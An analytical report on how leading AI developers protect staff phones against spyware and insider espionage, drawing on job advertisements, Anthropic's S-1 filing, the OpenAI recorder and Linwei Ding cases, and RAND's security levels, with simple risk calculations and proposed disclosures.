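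Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. The company told a newspaper that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for insider risk. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

These measures limit who gets into a room, but an authorised researcher may still carry in an infected phone. It is unclear whether OpenAI lets staff take phones into the tented spaces. Anthropic's access controls could help more if a phone is hacked, because they limit what an attacker can open with a stolen login.

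### What the job advertisements reveal

Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring counterintelligence staff quickly. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for this work by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives the same figures for Anthropic, citing the data company Revelio Labs, and reports 22 people at OpenAI, up from nine the year before. Nobody has said how many of these people, if any, protect staff phones.

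Huxiu also reports that OpenAI is advertising for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, at a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. It reports that in early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience, at $140,000 to $275,000.

OpenAI's advertisement for a senior investigator requires knowledge of four kinds of security software. One watches individual computers for signs of an attack, another looks for sensitive data leaving the company, a third flags unusual behaviour by a user, and the last collects security logs in one place. This strongly suggests that OpenAI monitors the computers it issues. It doesn't show whether OpenAI also monitors phones, and a company can advertise for skills in tools it only partly uses.

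Anthropic's advertisement for a threat intelligence engineer is more relevant to spyware. The engineer tracks hacking groups, especially those that target AI companies and cloud servers, and analyses malware and phishing sites. Someone in that job could warn staff about a new attack on iPhones, but Huxiu's description doesn't show that the job covers personal phones.

The duties of these teams could also discourage staff from asking for help. OpenAI's investigator looks for insider threats and works with human resources and the legal department. Anthropic's internal-risk staff conduct sensitive interviews. An employee who receives a spyware warning may not know whether the person who takes their report wants to protect or investigate them. A company can use the same experts for both jobs, but its written promises to people who report a warning have to bind these investigators too.

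Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-sharing site GitHub, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI and one of those people said that the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. It is unclear from the article whether staff can open Slack on personal phones. If they can, the restriction also limits what spyware on those phones can collect.

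### Anthropic's filing

Companies that sell shares to the US public must warn investors about serious risks to the business, so Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), submitted to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October, is a more formal source than a press statement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing.

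Anthropic tells investors that people "seeking employment under false identities" have already targeted it and that it expects more to do so. Another risk it names, according to Constantin, is that existing employees could come under pressure from rival companies or from people working for a state. In these warnings, Anthropic does not say how many false applicants it caught or whether any got a job.

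The warning about pressure is relevant to personal phones, though it doesn't mention them, because attackers can use spyware to collect material for blackmail. A company that takes this risk seriously has a reason to protect even phones that hold no work data.

*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) adds that the filing describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. The filing also warns that people of certain nationalities may need US government authorisation to see some technology or source code, even inside the United States. Anthropic therefore has both legal and security reasons to control which technical files reach which employees' devices.

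None of these passages shows whether Anthropic manages the phones that staff use for work or helps staff protect their other phones. Risk warnings are a poor source of such details because they are meant to tell investors what could go wrong, which a company can do without describing its defences.

Later documents may contain more. In 2023 the SEC adopted rules that require listed companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks and how the board oversees those risks. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so the rules should apply to it too. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have been listed for years. But the rules don't specifically require companies to discuss staff phones, and a few general paragraphs could be enough to comply.

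Safety frameworks, in which AI developers describe how they will handle dangerous models, are another possible source. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased model weights, but lets them redact details to protect security or trade secrets. A framework can meet the requirement on weights without mentioning phones, because weights are stored on servers.

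Companies can also revise their frameworks. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy over time, including a commitment on insider threats. This is a critic's reading, and readers can compare versions of the policy before accepting it. Weakening the insider-threat commitment would matter for phones because an attacker who uses a session stolen from an employee's phone looks much like an insider.

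### Four kinds of protection

The table lists computers and phones separately because a company can be strict about one and do nothing about the other. "Unclear" means that the press reports, job advertisements and filing passages described above don't settle the question. The company may have a policy, and may have published it elsewhere.

| Developer | Company-managed computers | Phones used for work | Personal phones with no work access | Help for staff who are personally targeted |
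|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably monitors them, judging by its job advertisement | Unclear | Unclear | Says it protects its "people"; details unclear |
| Anthropic | Access controls and insider-risk monitoring; coverage of computers unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Tracks groups that target AI companies; personal help unclear |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The table does not cover Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI or the Chinese developers, so it cannot be used to judge how open they are or how well they protect their staff. For the three companies it does cover, "unclear" is not evidence of weak security, because a company could give every senior researcher a second phone and a forensic specialist's number without disclosing it.

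### Why companies may keep the details secret

Disclosing some details would help an attacker. A spyware vendor that knows which scanner a company uses can test its implant against that scanner before the attack. If the vendor knows that the company checks only a phone's system version, it knows to falsify that version. A list of people with extra protection would also show attackers who is worth hacking.

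Companies have legal reasons for caution too. If a listed company tells investors that all its executives use hardened phones and one of them doesn't, shareholders may sue after a breach. A vague statement reduces that risk but is less useful to everyone else. Staff may also object if their employer publishes figures that let outsiders guess who has received a spyware warning.

But secrecy can also hide a weak programme, and outsiders can't tell when it does. AsiaOne reports that employees had complained for years about lax security before OpenAI found a recording device in a conference room in October. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. One person familiar with the matter said the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. The move may reflect commitment, how much needed fixing, or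 both.

Secrecy about staff devices also protects a company less than it seems to. OpenAI's job advertisement already shows which types of monitoring software its investigators need to know, and anyone who leaves the company knows its phone rules. The UK government and the European Commission have to worry about foreign intelligence services at least as much as an AI company does, yet the UK government publishes its policy on staff-owned phones, and the Commission's security team has described how it checks staff iPhones.

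### What companies could publish

A developer could publish results and promises while keeping the technical details and names private:

| Subject | Publish | Keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of high-risk staff who have a security key, a supported phone and a hardened mode switched on | Who is in the high-risk group, and who has an exemption |
| Updates | The deadline, and how often staff met it over the past year | Which phones are out of date now |
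| Support | What staff receive after a spyware warning, and how quickly | The names of the people who provide it |
| Outside testing | Who tested, when, what they were allowed to try, and how many serious problems remain | How to exploit a problem that the company hasn't fixed |

An attacker would gain little from the published column. One who reads that high-risk staff must install urgent updates within 24 hours learns only that an exploit may keep working for a day, which they could have guessed. The deadline might discourage an attacker who was counting on the exploit working for two weeks.

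Coverage rates are easy to misread. Suppose a company with 5,000 staff reports that 98% of them have security keys. The 100 without keys could be half of a high-risk group of 200, so the company should report that group separately.

A company that reports the share of high-risk staff using a hardened mode should also disclose how it got the number. It can check the software version of a phone that opens work apps, but it has to ask the owner about a personal phone with no work access. If 150 of 200 high-risk staff answer a survey and 141 say they use a hardened mode, the company could report 94%, even though only about 70% of the whole group said yes.

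A report of "no infections found" could mean that nobody examined a phone, so the company could also publish the number of examinations. Publishing both figures once a year and in rough ranges would prevent an attacker from working out whether a particular attempt succeeded.

Outside testing is the most valuable item because it doesn't depend on what the company says about itself. The testers don't need a real spyware exploit, because the company can give them a phone signed in to a test account with an ordinary researcher's permissions and ask them to find out how much they can access. They can also call the security team, pretend to be an employee who has received a spyware warning, and try to get a new login.

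Tests of this kind can embarrass a company. Huxiu reports that a vulnerability test of a third-party system at Anthropic reached meeting notes and pay information within 12 hours. But results may become public even if the company doesn't publish them. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. A company that publishes its own summary can at least explain what it has fixed since.

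### Questions to ask

Employees, board members and auditors can ask for details that a company won't publish. At Anthropic, directors elected by its Long-Term Benefit Trust will form a majority of the board, so they are in a strong position to insist on answers. An auditor should ask for records as well as explanations.

1. Which work systems can a personal phone open? The answer should cover internal AI tools, since an assistant that searches company documents could do the same for someone with a stolen session.
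2. What can the company see on a phone, and may anyone use that information to investigate a leak?
3. How many high-risk staff have a security key, an up-to-date phone and a hardened mode? How many of those phones did the company check, and how many answers did it take on trust?
4. Which executives have exemptions, and who approved them? Huxiu reports that security teams lack the power to overrule executives, and that about 90% of companies ignore the risk of spies compromising them.
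5. If Apple warns an employee of a spyware attack tonight, whom does the employee call, and how soon can a specialist examine the phone?
6. Does the help extend to partners, assistants and people who have recently left?
7. When did outsiders last test what an attacker could reach from an employee's phone, and which problems has the company still not fixed?
8. Has the company dropped or narrowed any published security commitment in the past year, and why?

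## Whether phone security matters when attackers have other ways in

Protecting staff phones does little to stop a government that already has someone inside an AI company, but it could stop one whose best option is spyware. A sceptic might argue against spending much on phones as follows:

1. A capable state wants an AI company's model weights or research secrets.
2. It has several ways to get them.
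3. It will choose the easiest.
4. So closing the phone route changes little.

States presumably want both model weights and research secrets, but phone security matters much more for protecting the secrets. Weights stay on servers, but a research method may fit into a few sentences, which a phone's microphone can pick up.

### The routes on RAND's list

There is good evidence that a state has several ways to steal an AI model's weights. The research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and listed 38 methods in nine categories. These include exploiting software flaws, stealing logins, bribing or blackmailing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery and seizing a building by force.

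Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, an update that covers research secrets and raises the total to 44 attack routes. The six additions include hiding recorders in meeting rooms, reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing secrets out of staff in friendly conversation.

Personal devices appear in both lists. RAND cites spyware that used four zero-days to infect the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. It also describes how attackers reached the password manager LastPass through an employee's home computer, exploiting a software flaw that the maker had fixed more than two years earlier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an attacker who controls a phone near sensitive work can watch or listen without stealing any files.

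RAND also defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. The table shows the phone measures that the 2026 update lists for protecting research secrets.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Budget for one operation | Measures for phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | None specific to phones |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | The company manages phones that open research systems |
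| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million | No personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million | Lockdown Mode or similar on phones used for research; personal devices stay out of secure areas |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Staff discuss the secrets only in approved secure places |

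In 2024 RAND said the fifth security level was "currently not possible" for model weights. Mercenary spyware also makes the lower levels less reassuring, because an attacker with a level 3 budget can buy exploits that it might never have been able to develop itself. An attack costs around half a million euros per target.

RAND warns that different kinds of attack can be independent paths to a model's weights, so spending more on one defence doesn't make up for a gap in another. This applies to every defence, so it isn't a reason for sceptics to single out phone security. Even perfect vetting of employees, for example, won't protect a conversation from spyware on an honest employee's phone.

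### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September 2026, an OpenAI team that searches for surveillance devices found an audio recorder in a conference room in San Francisco. Someone had plugged it into the back of a television and hidden it with toilet paper. According to the FBI, executives often used the room to discuss confidential research, product plans and dealings with governments (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*).

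On 9 October, the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets, and no court has convicted him.

According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the criminal complaint says that cameras recorded Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no permission to use it. After finding the recorder, OpenAI put a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. He also allegedly left a bag containing his identification and a second recorder in another room. Forlini reports that, according to the FBI, he had used his spouse's account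 to ask a chatbot about building recorders and encrypting the recordings.

OpenAI fired him and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data. That statement came while the investigation was still under way and doesn't cover what people said in the room. Forlini reports that neither OpenAI nor the FBI had found evidence of a leak.

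It is unclear whether a government was involved. In October, prosecutors told the court that Alfozan was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets Alfozan's wife and infant son used to leave for Saudi Arabia.

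In a request for Alfozan's release, his lawyer wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the request wrongly assumed their investigation was complete. On 24 November a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond. By 3 December prosecutors were asking the court to revoke it, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

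No phone setting would have stopped this recorder, which supports the sceptic's view. But if the charge is true, someone risked prison to record conversations, which suggests how valuable they can be. Spyware on an executive's phone could have captured the same conversations. Searchers found the recorder in the room, but they would probably have missed an infected phone that an executive carried in and out.

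### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts each of economic espionage and trade secret theft. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The stolen secrets concerned Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer.

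While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. He told potential investors that he could adapt Google's designs to build his own AI supercomputer. He downloaded the documents to his personal computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

A judge threw out part of the verdict on 20 August 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld his conviction for stealing trade secrets, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and ruled that the evidence didn't prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government.

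Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Sanctions are a government decision and don't restore the espionage verdict.

Ding's case is good evidence that an insider can take valuable secrets without hacking. He already had access to the documents, and even a feeble plan went on for about a year. But the sceptic's argument is about what a state would choose, and no court has found that a state directed either man.

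Public cases may also make insiders look more common than they are, because arrests and trials are public while successful hacking often stays secret. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### Why the easiest route differs between attackers

Around 100 countries have bought commercial intrusion software, but probably few have an agent inside Anthropic or OpenAI. Placing a trained candidate in a company is expensive and slow, while a government that already has a spyware licence could try to hack an employee's phone this week. RAND notes that one more operation costs a state much less than the first, because the state can reuse its tools.

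The sceptic can reply that attackers have easy routes besides recruiting an insider. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. This weakens the case for phone security at a company that hasn't fixed such problems. But spyware on a phone can record the chief executive's private conversations, which an exposed password may not reveal.

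Hacking from abroad also carries less risk of arrest. Alfozan was in custody nine days after OpenAI found the recorder, while a spyware operator can work from a government office in another country. When an insider is arrested, the official who recruited them doesn't go to prison, but the insider can name that official and embarrass the government, and the next recruit may ask for more money.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a real operation to combine several routes, and a compromised phone can make the others easier. Messages about debts or resentment might show which employee would accept a bribe. A calendar and a few voice recordings could help someone impersonate a manager. The LastPass attackers combined routes in a similar way, though they started with an employee's home computer rather than a phone. They installed software that recorded the employee's keystrokes, then used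 the captured password to reach sensitive company data.

### What closing the phone route changes

A simple calculation shows when the sceptic is right. Suppose an attacker tries every route, and success on one doesn't affect the chance of success on another. The phone works with probability *p*, and at least one of the other routes works with probability *q*. The total chance of success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

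If the company closes the phone route completely, only *q* remains, so the total falls by *p*(1 − *q*). The table uses an invented 20% chance for the phone route.

| Chance that another route works | Total with the phone route open | Total with it closed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 90% | 2 points |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| 10% | 28% | 10% | 18 points |

Phone security therefore matters more as a company improves its other defences. Leading AI companies may now be closer to the top row, given the security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. The 20% figure is probably too high for model weights, because a phone rarely gives direct access to them, but it may be too low for a conversation in the same room as the phone.

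The result also depends on how many attackers there are. Suppose ten governments attack independently. Two each have a 90% chance of succeeding without hacking a phone, and the other eight each have a 10% chance. Closing the phone route reduces the expected number of successful governments from about 4.1 to 2.6, but the chance that at least one succeeds stays above 99%.

Preventing some thefts could help a company a lot if each government keeps what it steals to itself, but it helps very little if the first thief is likely to publish or share the secrets. A thief might publish model weights, but a government has less reason to pass on details of a company's negotiating position.

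### When the routes depend on each other

The routes are often not independent of each other. The table varies how they are connected and, except where noted, keeps the 20% and 50% chances from above.

| Connection between the routes | Total with the phone route open | Total with it closed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| The phone works only when another route would work too | 50% | 50% | 0 |
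| The phone works only when every other route fails | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| The attacker moves its effort to other routes, raising their chance to 55% | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| The phone reveals no secrets itself but raises the other routes' chance to 80% | 56% | 50% | 6 points |

The second row is the sceptic's best case. It might describe a careless company, where attackers who can infect a phone also have several other ways in. The third row is closer to a company that guards its buildings and networks well but ignores personal phones.

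The fourth row shows substitution, the main idea behind the sceptic's argument. If the attacker could raise the other routes' chance to 60%, closing the phone route would achieve nothing. But an attacker can't easily use money and exploits meant for phones to get an agent inside the company, so substitution is unlikely to be complete. The 56% in the last row is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5. Even a phone with no company secrets on it can be worth protecting if it helps an attacker find another way in.

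### Protecting staff for their own sake

An infected phone exposes an employee's medical records, family conversations and private photographs, and it may endanger relatives in another country. The employee suffers this harm whether or not the attacker gets the model weights by another route. Sceptics of phone security overlook it because they count only the company's losses.

The employer has a particular duty to protect employees because the job is often what makes them targets. A company that sends staff to a dangerous place normally pays for their protection, even if it could replace them. The same reasoning supports paying for a new phone, a forensic specialist and help for an employee's partner. It doesn't justify unlimited spending, or requiring protection that employees don't want on their own phones.

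### How phone security ranks against other defences

There seems to be no public study comparing these measures at an AI company, so this ranking by cost and effect is a judgement.

| Rank | Measure | Cost | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Login security: security keys, short sessions and a second person's approval for sensitive actions | Low | Large, because it limits what an attacker can do with a stolen login from any source |
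| 2 | Controls on weights: fewer people with access, and systems that let staff use weights without copying them | High, and slows research | Very large for weights, but small for research secrets |
| 3 | Insider measures: vetting, sharing secrets only with those who need them, and searching rooms for recorders | Medium to high, and can damage trust | Large for research secrets, moderate for weights |
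| 4 | Phone hardening for those most at risk | Low | Small for weights, moderate for conversations and logins |

Login security comes first because it is cheap and reduces the damage from an infected phone. Controls on weights may prevent the most serious loss, but experts disagree about how strict they need to be. Some told RAND that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a large cut unnecessary or impractical. Measures against insider threats might have stopped Ding earlier, for example by detecting his uploads of documents to a personal account.

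Phone hardening may be worth doing before measures that reduce risk more, because it can cost less for each percentage point of risk removed. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers have a 20% chance of success through phones and a 50% chance through other routes, which gives them a 60% chance overall. A $500,000 phone programme that halves the phone route's chance to 10% lowers the overall chance to 55%, at $100,000 per percentage point. Stronger controls on model weights that cost $20 million and cut the other routes' chance to 30% would instead lower the overall chance from 60% to 44%, at $1.25 million per point. The phone programme is better value, although the weight controls reduce the risk more. A company can replace these figures with its own estimates.

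In the same example, phone hardening reduces the total by 7 points instead of 5 if the company has already strengthened its controls on weights. A company that postpones phone security while it works on bigger problems should therefore come back to it afterwards.

RAND generally recommends getting the measures at one level working well before investing in the next. A company that followed this strictly might leave Lockdown Mode until level 4. But the levels group measures by the attacker they should stop, not by expense or effort, and an employee can turn on Lockdown Mode in minutes for free. It is easier to justify postponing work that takes up specialists' time, such as regularly scanning hundreds of phones for spyware.
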